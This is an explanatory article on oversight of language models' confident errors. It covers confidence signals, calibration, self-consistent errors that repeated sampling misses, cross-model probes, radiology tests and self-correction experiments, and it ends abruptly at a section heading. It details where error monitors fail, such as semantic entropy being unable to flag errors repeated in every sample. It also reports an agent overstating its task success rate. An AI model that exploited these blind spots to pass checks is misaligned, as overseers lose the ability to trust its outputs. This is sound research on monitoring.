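# Overseeing AI systems on the errors they are most confident about

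## Confident errors and how confidence is measured

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting it one small piece at a time, and some of what they write is false. Much of the work of overseeing them is finding false outputs before someone acts on them. Nobody has time to check everything, so a common approach is to give each output a number that measures how sure the model is, called a confidence signal. Outputs with a high number are accepted, and the rest go to a person or a slower automatic check. A confident error is a wrong output for which the chosen signal is high, so it is accepted without further checking.

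When asked which country the Battle of Waterloo took place in, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered "France" instead of Belgium. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the model's probability for that answer at 0.989. A confidence filter with any sensible threshold would have sent the same mistake to a reviewer at a probability of, say, 0.4, but at 0.989 it cannot distinguish the mistake from a correct answer.

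Such errors are not rare. Huang and colleagues put 22,267 trivia questions to five chat models and counted an error as confident if the answer's probability was at least 0.95. Mistral-7B gave 5,499 answers that met this threshold, and about one in four (1,366) were wrong. It made another 11,605 errors below the threshold, so by this measure most of its errors came with some sign of doubt. All five models are small by current standards, although the largest, Qwen3-14B, made more confident errors than any of the others.

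### Confident errors and endorsed errors

An endorsed error is a wrong output that the model or person that produced it still affirms when asked to check it. Confident errors and endorsed errors overlap, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question and still reject that answer when it appears in a new prompt.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this on Google's Gemma 3 27B with 7,227 trivia questions. They switched off random sampling, so the model always gave its most probable answer and would repeat it if given the same prompt. It got 75.5% right. They then showed the model each of its answers and asked it whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Gemma affirmed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. It rejected the other 32% of its wrong answers, even though it would give them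 again if asked the same questions. The probability the model assigned to a wrong answer predicted no better than chance whether it would affirm or reject that answer.

Producing an answer and judging a finished one can give different results because they are different computations over the same stored knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to human memory, where someone can fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. The computation that produces an answer can't count against it, because the answer is whichever candidate that computation scored highest.

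### The main confidence signals

The most direct signal of confidence is token probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one, and the token probability is the probability of the one it picked. Most answers have several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities penalises long answers. Huang and colleagues instead use the geometric mean, which is the *T*-th root of the product of all *T* token probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, the product is 0.88 and the geometric mean is 0.96. The answer clears a 0.95 threshold even though the first token, where the model in effect chose one name over another, had a probability of only 0.90. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using only the first token's probability, or the gap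 between that probability and the runner-up's.

Token probability depends on wording as well as on facts. One version of Mistral-7B tended to answer in full sentences, so some of the probability went to filler words unrelated to the fact in question. Huang and colleagues counted only 13 confident errors from it at a threshold of 0.95, but 1,473 at 0.80.

Some services hide token probabilities from users, but users can still ask a model to rate its own certainty as a number, called its stated confidence. This number is easy to get, but for some models it doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. About 68% of its factual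 answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 80 or more.

Ordinary users see neither number, only wording such as "I think" or "it might be". Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had two raters code the unprompted hedges in five open models' answers to 142 factual questions. Each question had a complete version and a version missing a key reference ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and wrong guesses at the incomplete questions contained hedges about as rarely as other wrong answers.

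P(True) measures how strongly a model endorses its own answer. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows it the answer and asks whether it is correct, yes or no. The researcher then reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than the reply itself. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two. If "Yes" gets 0.72 and "No" gets 0.08, P(True) is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. A value above one half means that "Yes" is the more probable reply.

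Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and calculate the share of answers that agree. This requires some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and at higher values it picks others more often. Generating five answers takes about five times as much computing as generating one, but the method needs no access to the model's internals.

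Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping sampled answers that mean the same thing, so that "France" and "It was in France" are counted together. The entropy of the groups is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If eight samples out of ten mean France and two mean Belgium, the entropy is 0.50. If the ten split evenly over five countries, it is 1.61. If all ten say France, it is zero, the same as for ten correct answers.

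Unlike these methods, a probe uses the model's activations to predict whether an answer is right. Activations are the numbers each layer produces as the model processes text (5,376 per token in each layer of Gemma 3 27B). To build a probe, a researcher records the activations for many answers already marked right or wrong and fits a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that predicts the mark from the activations. The researcher then runs the classifier on new answers. This requires access to the model's internals and a supply of marked answers, and the probe can only detect differences that exist in the activations.

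These signals can give different results for the same answer. Huang and colleagues took errors with a token probability of at least 0.95 and sampled again at a temperature of 0.7. Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong answer for about 68% of its errors, and Qwen3-8B for 72%. The rest were confident by token probability but unstable under resampling. Whether an error counts as confident therefore depends on the signal and the threshold, and a claim that a method catches confident errors means little until both are known.

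### Calibration and ranking

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. The first is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, and the error is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each.

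Ranking is the ability to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, regardless of the exact scores. Researchers measure it with the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model gives three right answers with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.5. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the lower confidence in five of them (the exception is 0.7 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the five confidences keep the same order but are spaced evenly from 0.95 to 0.99, the AUROC is still 0.83, but the average confidence is 97% and only 60% of the answers are right. Conversely, a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every answer has perfect calibration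 and an AUROC of 0.5.

Models' confidence scores are often fairly good at ranking right answers above wrong ones but poorly calibrated. On one set of trivia questions, Xie and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.78 and a calibration error of 0.41, with barely half its answers right. They attribute the overconfidence to the later stages of training, which reward preferred answers. A fixed rescaling can lower the scores to match the model's actual accuracy, but it can't change their order, so a wrong answer that ranked above most right answers will still do so.

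| Signal | Model | AUROC | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Stated confidence | Gemma 3 27B | 0.74 | Kumaran and colleagues |
| Stated confidence | Apple's on-device model | 0.53 | Pandey and colleagues |
| Agreement among five samples | Apple's on-device model | 0.75 | Pandey and colleagues |
| P(True) | Five open models | 0.75–0.86 | Xie and colleagues |
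| Unprompted hedging | Five open models | 0.56 | Sadi and colleagues |

Comparisons across studies are rough because the question sets and models differ. Comparisons within a single model are safer, and the two rows for Apple's model differ strikingly. Its stated confidence was close to useless, while five samples of its answers were fairly informative.

### What a review of unsure answers misses

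An invented example shows what a signal like this does for a reviewer. A model gives 1,000 answers, and 300 are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Unsure | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The reviewer has time to read 200 answers and reads every one the model was unsure about. This catches 100 of the 300 errors, compared with about 60 if the reviewer had picked 200 answers at random, so the confidence signal is useful. But the other 200 errors are in answers the reviewer never reads, so checking the unsure answers more carefully would not catch them.

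The AUROC of this signal is about 0.60, counting ties as half. That is slightly better than the hedging that Sadi and colleagues measured, where hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. The invented signal can't separate right from wrong among the 800 confident answers, because it gives them all the same label. A graded score can still help a little with confident answers. When Huang and colleagues took only the answers that Mistral-7B gave with a probability of at least 0.95, 74.6% were correct. Discarding the least probable fifth raised accuracy to 77.7%.

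### Three questions to ask of a check

Catching the other 200 errors requires a different kind of check, which could come from the model itself, a probe, a second model or a human reviewer. Three questions help to judge these options.

A model that rereads its own answer works from the same stored knowledge that produced the error. A reference book or a test result adds outside information, but even that may not be enough to correct the error. Huang and colleagues put reference text in Mistral-7B's prompt containing the right answer to questions it had confidently got wrong. The text corrected 57% of the errors, after an allowance for the change of format, and 32% stayed wrong.

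How much a check helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the author's. If an author and a checker each get 20% of cases wrong and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If they get the same cases wrong, both are wrong in 20%, and the checker adds nothing. Simhi and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that different models make different errors. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and then got wrong under a differently worded prompt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave Greenland's national animal as the polar bear, then as the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and accurate. For pairs of models that both had the knowledge, the overlap between their sets of such errors was only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. However, these sets include hesitant errors as well as confident ones,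 and the confident ones might overlap more.

A check's average catch rate over all errors can hide a low catch rate on confident ones, so it matters whether anyone tested it on confident errors separately. In the invented example, a check that catches 90% of the unsure errors and 10% of the confident ones finds 110 out of 300. That may seem respectable for a filter that takes little compute, but the check misses 180 of the 200 confident errors, which matter most. Simhi and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Depending on the model and the signal, between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge were high-certainty. Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low did well on errors overall but much worse on that group.

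Like AI systems, doctors decide under uncertainty and are sometimes confident but wrong, and medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. Researchers have tested outside checks on doctors' decisions in controlled studies, and health services have used some of those checks across whole screening programmes.

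## Wrong answers repeated in every sample

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers disagree is one of the better ways to find its mistakes, but it misses wrong answers that the model gives every time. The method worked fairly well on Apple's on-device model. It relies on a model guessing differently each time when it lacks the relevant fact and repeating the same answer when it has the fact.

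Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample "self-consistent errors" and tested how well existing detectors find them. They first generate the model's main answer with random sampling switched off. They then draw 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and use an automatic test to check whether each is equivalent in meaning to the main answer. The test treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. A wrong main answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 15 are equivalent to it, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

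The low temperature makes fifteen matching answers more likely, so a model can give them without being nearly certain. Suppose a model is choosing between two one-word answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.8 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises 0.8 to 0.94. The chance that all 15 samples give the wrong answer is then about 40%, compared with 3.5% at a temperature of 1. Some self-consistent errors would therefore look slightly unsure by another signal.

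Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used trivia questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ. As model size increased, inconsistent errors fell sharply, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So repeated sampling misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

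These counts don't show what happened to individual questions. A larger model might repeat the same errors in every sample as a smaller one, or it might correct some of them and start giving the same wrong answer every time to questions where the smaller model's answers varied. Either is consistent with a level count.

### How the detectors scored

For each model and question collection, Tan and colleagues built two test sets, one in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent and one in which they were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and of right answers, so a difference in score reflects the kind of error. They ran the detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which gives eight AUROC scores for each detector and kind of error.

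| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question collection | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy went from among the best detectors to the worst, largely because of how it is calculated. If every sample of a wrong answer has the same meaning, its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so the detector can never rank it as more suspect than a right answer. It can only tie with right answers that also have zero entropy, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The AUROC is therefore half the share of right answers with zero entropy, so it is at most 0.5.

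Six of the eight scores were below 0.5. The other two were slightly above it, presumably because Tan and colleagues calculated entropy from ten samples, and an error that was stable in one set of samples can vary in another. The lowest score, 0.36, was for a Mistral model on science questions. If its errors all had zero entropy, about 72% of its right answers did too, and the other 28% had higher entropy than any of the errors. A reviewer who started with the most varied answers would then have read that 28% before reaching any self-consistent error. Drawing more samples wouldn't help much, since a model that gives the same answer 15 times will probably give it again.

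The performance of P(True) fell less, which fits the evidence that a model can reject an answer it would always produce. But its performance still fell by between 0.09 and 0.15 on every model and question collection.

This weakness lowers a detector's overall score more when more of the errors are self-consistent. If both types of error are scored against the same set of right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the two separate AUROCs, weighted by each type's share of the errors. Take a detector that scores 0.90 on inconsistent errors and 0.45 on self-consistent ones. If one error in five is self-consistent, its overall score is 0.81. If half are, the score drops to 0.68, although the detector hasn't changed. Replacing the model with a larger one could be enough to cause this drop.

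### Adding a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues' remedy relies on different models repeating different errors. When they gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Llama's size must partly explain the low overlap, since a model five times larger should get more of the questions right anyway.

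The method, a cross-model probe, passes the question and the first model's answer once through a second model, called the verifier, which doesn't write anything. A probe on the verifier's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong, and another probe does the same with the first model's activations. The final score is (1 − λ) times the first model's score plus λ times the verifier's, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers choose on a separate set of marked answers.

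When probes were trained on one question collection and tested on the other, adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. One extra pass through a second model takes much less compute than generating the 10 to 20 extra answers needed to sample from both models. The method needs answers marked right or wrong for training. It also needs access to both models' activations, which rules out most commercial services. Even with the verifier, every score on self-consistent errors stayed below the matching score on inconsistent ones.

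Comparing verifiers helps explain where the gain comes from. For Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on the model's own activations scored 0.825 and a probe on the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.813, but the two together scored 0.845. The smaller model was no better at judging answers, so the gain had to come from its errors being different. Once the verifier was large enough, the first model's own activations added almost nothing. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination, and with Qwen2.5-72B as verifier, the best weight for the first model's activations was zero.

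### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, or despite having learned it. Simhi and colleagues sort errors by whether the model has the right answer stored and by how certain it is of the wrong one.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Lacks the right answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

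Measuring a model's certainty is easier than establishing that it has a fact stored. Simhi and colleagues put each question after three solved examples and collected six answers, one with random sampling off and five at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did, and they left out the few questions in between. For their three models, about two thirds of the trivia answers counted as known, compared with just under a third of the answers in Natural Questions, a harder collection.

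They checked this classification with steering, which takes the model's average activations for right answers, subtracts the average for wrong ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on facts classified as known and 5% to 7% of errors on those classified as unknown. The groups clearly differ, but steering left most errors in the known group uncorrected, so this is weak evidence about any single question.

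Simhi and colleagues found that 9% to 43% of errors on known facts were high-certainty. High-certainty errors are a much smaller share of all known questions. Mistral-7B got about 9% of its known Natural Questions wrong under realistic prompts. About 40% of its errors on known facts were high-certainty by token probability and 20% by semantic entropy, so it made high-certainty errors on roughly 4% or 2% of the questions it could answer.

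Simhi and colleagues set the boundary between high and low certainty at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They used equal numbers of each, which made the boundary stricter and lowered the count of high-certainty errors. Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its errors as the 9B version, which fits what Tan and colleagues found about model size.

Some of these errors recur when the prompt changes, more often than chance would predict. When certainty was measured by semantic entropy on Natural Questions, the sets of high-certainty errors from two different prompts overlapped by 13% to 27%, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. Still, most high-certainty errors under one prompt were not high-certainty errors under another, which suggests rewording the question between samples instead of sending the same prompt 15 times. Rewording could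 expose an error when the model has the right answer stored, but it would do less for a misconception that the model has learned as fact.

### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training as causes, but they tested neither. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally why models state falsehoods, and parts of its explanation help to separate errors that vary from errors that repeat.

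Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. They also prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been trained to predict text, and whose probabilities are well calibrated, should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. These errors tend to vary between samples because no wrong date is much more probable than the others, so semantic entropy is good at finding them.

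If the training text repeats a misconception more often than its correction, a model that predicts the text accurately will give the misconception a high probability. Its token probabilities can then accurately estimate what people write while being a poor guide to what is true. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models reproduce errors in their training data, although later training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

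They also note that earlier surveys list spurious correlations among the causes of false output. One of Simhi and colleagues' examples looks like a case of this. Asked which ocean the Java Trench is part of, Mistral-7B first correctly answered the Indian Ocean. After an instruction to stick to facts, it answered the Pacific, where most of the best-known trenches are. This explanation is only a guess, but a strong association between "trench" and "Pacific" would push every sample toward the same wrong answer.

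Grading helps explain why models answer when they could say "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

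They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, and a model with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

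This should discourage guesses like the three birthdays. It would do less about a misconception that the model holds at 98% confidence, because the model would still expect to gain by answering. The model would have to learn from the penalties that 98% is too high, which would require training questions that cover similar misconceptions.

Training may also turn varying errors into repeated ones. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Simhi and colleagues saw something similar in Mistral-7B. About a fifth of the errors on known facts had a probability of at least 0.5 in the base model, and a similar share had a probability of at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. If later training concentrates probability on one answer, a model that used to spread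 its guesses could start repeating one of them. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it.

### What confidence flags catch

Confidence flags can still be useful. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested them for deciding which answers go to a human reviewer. They trained a linear classifier on the final-layer activations of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, to produce a confidence score. On 10,705 answers, of which 81% were right, the trained score had an AUROC of about 0.88. Token probability reached 0.80 with no training, and the model's stated confidence was close to chance.

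At a threshold of 0.5, the trained score accepted 76% of the right answers, and 95% of the answers it accepted were right. These figures imply that a reviewer who read only the rejected answers would read about 35% of all answers and find about 83% of the errors, compared with about 35% of the errors if they read the same number of answers at random.

More than 98% of the answers were to questions from SQuAD, where the answer appears in a passage given to the model. The rest were to questions from TruthfulQA, which gives no passage and uses common misconceptions as the wrong options. On those 164 answers, the trained score's AUROC was only 0.62 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.70). The sample is small, and the classifier's training data included few such questions. Still, the score did worst on the questions most likely to produce the errors that Tan and colleagues worry about.

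Confidence scores can also determine when a model uses more computing to reason at length. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) tested this and found that it cut the use of long reasoning by 25% to 30% while preserving accuracy, and consistently beat choosing at random. The benefit varied by task, and perfect decisions about when to reason at length would have done considerably better.

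Results are less encouraging for agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks predicted a success rate of 77%, when the actual rate was 22%. These figures show that the model was poorly calibrated, but not whether it gave its successful attempts higher scores than its failed ones. A threshold based on treating the scores as actual probabilities of success would still let most of the failures through.

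### Larger models and radiology

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and larger ones might be less sure of their serious mistakes. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models, the largest with 685 billion parameters, on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to significant harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the agreement among its repeated samples, with 100% meaning that every sample chose the same option.

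Without reference material, average confidence was 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for high-risk wrong ones. High-risk errors made up 12.0% of all answers, and two thirds of them (8.0% of answers) had confidence of at least 80%. Wind and colleagues tried taking a majority vote over repeated samples in some models, and it barely changed their error rates, as one would expect if the samples already agreed.

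Outside information made a much larger difference. When the prompt included a short explanation by a clinician who knew the right answer, high-risk errors fell to 2.6% of answers and confident high-risk errors to 1.6%. No real deployment would have such an explanation, so this is an upper limit on the benefit. A more realistic system that searched a radiology reference site in several steps raised accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but confident high-risk errors stayed at 8.0% and average confidence in high-risk errors rose to 93.0%.

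The models also shared more of their errors than one would expect from Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models chose a high-risk option. Multiple choice makes such overlap more likely, since there are only three or four wrong options, but the overlap is still a reason not to assume that a second model will disagree with the first.

Commercial models have been improving quickly at radiology. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% accuracy for Google's model, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists on RadLE, a test of difficult cases from Ashoka University in India. The second version, RadLE 2.0, also scores confidence. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the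 new version's design and the results for 16 models on 200 cases.

Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know" for zero points. A right answer at high confidence earns full points, and a wrong one loses the same number. This is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a target of 0.5, because a fully confident answer gains points on average only if it is more likely right than wrong. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

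Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of any model, close to that of the radiologists, but did not have the highest confidence-weighted score. According to The Decoder, several leading commercial models made many misdiagnoses with high confidence, and several models would have scored much better if they had declined more cases. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine answered almost every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

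A model can lower its "hallucination rate" on some tests by declining the questions it is least sure about, while still repeating all its confident errors. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved this rate for its Muse Spark 1.1 model because the model more often declined to answer when it would have been wrong. A rate that falls in this way measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining, not how confident it is in its guesses.

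## Models asked to check their own work

After a confidence score, the simplest check is to ask the model to review its own answer. This requires no second system, access to activations or reviewer. If the model doesn't correct an error, it may not know enough to see the mistake, in which case more knowledge would help. Or it may know enough but fail to use that knowledge, in which case a different prompt or different training would help.

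Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two explanations by putting the same error, word for word, in two places. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or its own. In one condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as "1 + 1" and "The answer is 3", and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own turn and lets the model continue. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own turn, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

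The self-correction blind spot is the share of the model's ability to correct an error that disappears when the error is in its own turn:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Suppose accuracy is 80% when the error is in the user's message and 28.4% when it is in the model's own turn. The blind spot is then 1 − 28.4/80, or 64.5%.

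That is also the average Tsui found across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Two commercial models did somewhat better, with 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The open models' average accuracy on the three test sets was as follows.

| Test set | Error in own turn | Own turn, then "Wait" | Error in user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 96% | 91% |
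| School maths with a planted mistake | 18% | 80% | 88% |
| Harder maths with another model's mistake | 20% | 50% | 62% |

The middle column shows the results of adding the word "Wait" after the error, which cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Nobody had asked these models to check their work, so the blind spot measures how often they correct themselves unprompted, and "Wait" works as a short prompt to check. However, the test added "Wait" only after wrong answers. A deployed system would have to add it after right answers too, and the model might then change some of them to wrong ones.

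### Why the blind spot exists

Tsui's explanation is that most models rarely see corrections in training. In five common collections of example answers for chat models, the median example contained no words like "wait", "however" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. People who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so those answers rarely include a mistake followed by its correction.

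Two experiments support this. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples containing corrections, and its blind spot on the three test sets shrank by 76%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths. Tsui also computed the average difference in the model's activations between errors in its own turn and errors in the user's message, then subtracted that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. On school maths, this raised Llama's accuracy from 2% to 26%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had no effect.

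A model can have a small blind spot and still fail to catch most errors, because the formula is a ratio. A version of Llama 8B trained on reasoning examples reached the right answer on the harder maths 49% of the time wherever the error was, so its blind spot was about zero even though about half the errors still led to wrong answers.

### Errors the models made themselves

All of these errors came from a researcher or another model. The model under test might never have made them, and its own knowledge often contradicted them. A natural error, by contrast, comes from the model's own knowledge and processing.

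Tsui tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on natural errors, which were mistakes in maths and factual answers that the models had made and left uncorrected. Accuracy in the model's own turn is therefore zero by definition, and the formula gives no useful result. Tsui instead moved each error into a user's message to the model that had made it. The models then reached the right answer for only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the source of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B had reached the right answer for 65% of planted mistakes in school maths, but did so for only 4% to 10% of its own maths errors.

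Harder questions explain part of that gap. When Tsui left out the two most difficult sources of maths problems, the three models' shares rose to between 10% and 13%, which still leaves nearly nine errors in ten.

The remainder has two possible explanations. The model may lack the knowledge to reach the right answer, in which case showing it the error as someone else's can't help. Or the error may be an endorsed one, which the model affirms no matter who seems to have written it. Tsui's scoring can't separate these cases because it counts only correct final answers. A model that rejected the error but gave another wrong answer would score the same as one that agreed with the error. The difference matters a lot for oversight, because a rejected answer can go to a human reviewer even if the model has nothing better to offer.

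Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma 3 27B's verdict on its first answer separately from its second attempt. Gemma rejected 32% of its wrong answers and changed nearly all of those, but only about a third of the new answers were right. So it rejected and fixed roughly 10% of its errors, close to the top of Tsui's range, though it had rejected about three times as many. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

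Gemma's rejections of its own answers are a fairly good flag for errors. A reviewer who read only the rejected answers would read about 680 of the 7,227, and more than four in five of those would be wrong, because Gemma rejected only 2% of its right answers. The reviewer would miss the other 1,200 or so errors, which tended to be ones for which Gemma had also stated high confidence. Among wrong answers, stated confidence separated those Gemma affirmed from those it rejected with an AUROC of 0.74. To a fair extent, then, self-review catches the same errors that low stated confidence would already have flagged.

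Kumaran and colleagues also looked for ways to predict which errors Gemma could fix. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right. A probe on its activations just after the original answer predicted this slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.61. The same method reached 0.77 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.86 on Gemma in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Such a probe could help decide when to accept a revision, but an AUROC of 0.61 is too low to rely on it much for trivia questions.

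### Why planted errors are easier

Kumaran and colleagues compared how well Gemma detected its own wrong answers with how well it detected wrong answers it hadn't produced. They measured detection with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as a model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma scored 1.67 on its own answers, 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible ones from elsewhere, and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. Tests that use planted errors therefore overstate how well a model can criticise its own work, especially when the errors are crude.

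Training on planted errors has the same problem. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial mistakes into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them. This skill transferred poorly to the models' own mistakes, even when the artificial ones were of similar kinds. Sometimes a model noticed its error and then repeated it. Tsui's retrained Llama may have the same weakness, since its 76% improvement was measured on errors it hadn't made itself.

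### Changing the label on a claim

A model might still be better at correcting its own errors if they seemed to come from another source. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, studied this in agents, which write intermediate reasoning into blocks labelled as thoughts. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a thought block and kept only the tasks on which the agent carried on without correcting it. In one condition, they then asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In the others, they made the same request after adding an exact copy of the claim as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

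A new label significantly raised the share of explicit corrections in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, each with 30 problems. The largest gain in each of those 10 was between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the planted arithmetic when it appeared only as a thought, but rejected it 87% of the time when a copy appeared as a memory. Repetition alone doesn't explain this. For Qwen2.5-72B, copying the claim into a second thought block added 7 points, while copying it into memory added 53. Warning the same model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made explicit corrections less common.

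The agents' final answers changed much less, and none of the differences were statistically significant. Many agents had recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one. The relabelling mostly made them say that the claim was wrong, which is useful to someone reading the transcript but isn't the same as correcting a wrong answer.

A larger difficulty is that Chen and colleagues already knew which claim was wrong. A system in actual use would have to find the wrong claim first, or relabel every claim and accept that the model might then reject some correct ones. Chen and colleagues also took their test problems from a pool chosen because the models had failed on them, so the gains are little evidence of how common such failures are.

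A model can often explain an error well once someone has pointed it out, and it is easy to mistake this for an ability to find errors. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and genders. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right, below the 33% expected from guessing, with an average stated confidence of 88%. After Lee revealed the answers, the model named its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Three exam answers are a very narrow test, but being able to recognize its stereotyping afterwards had clearly not helped the model avoid it when answering.

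### Do reasoning models correct themselves?

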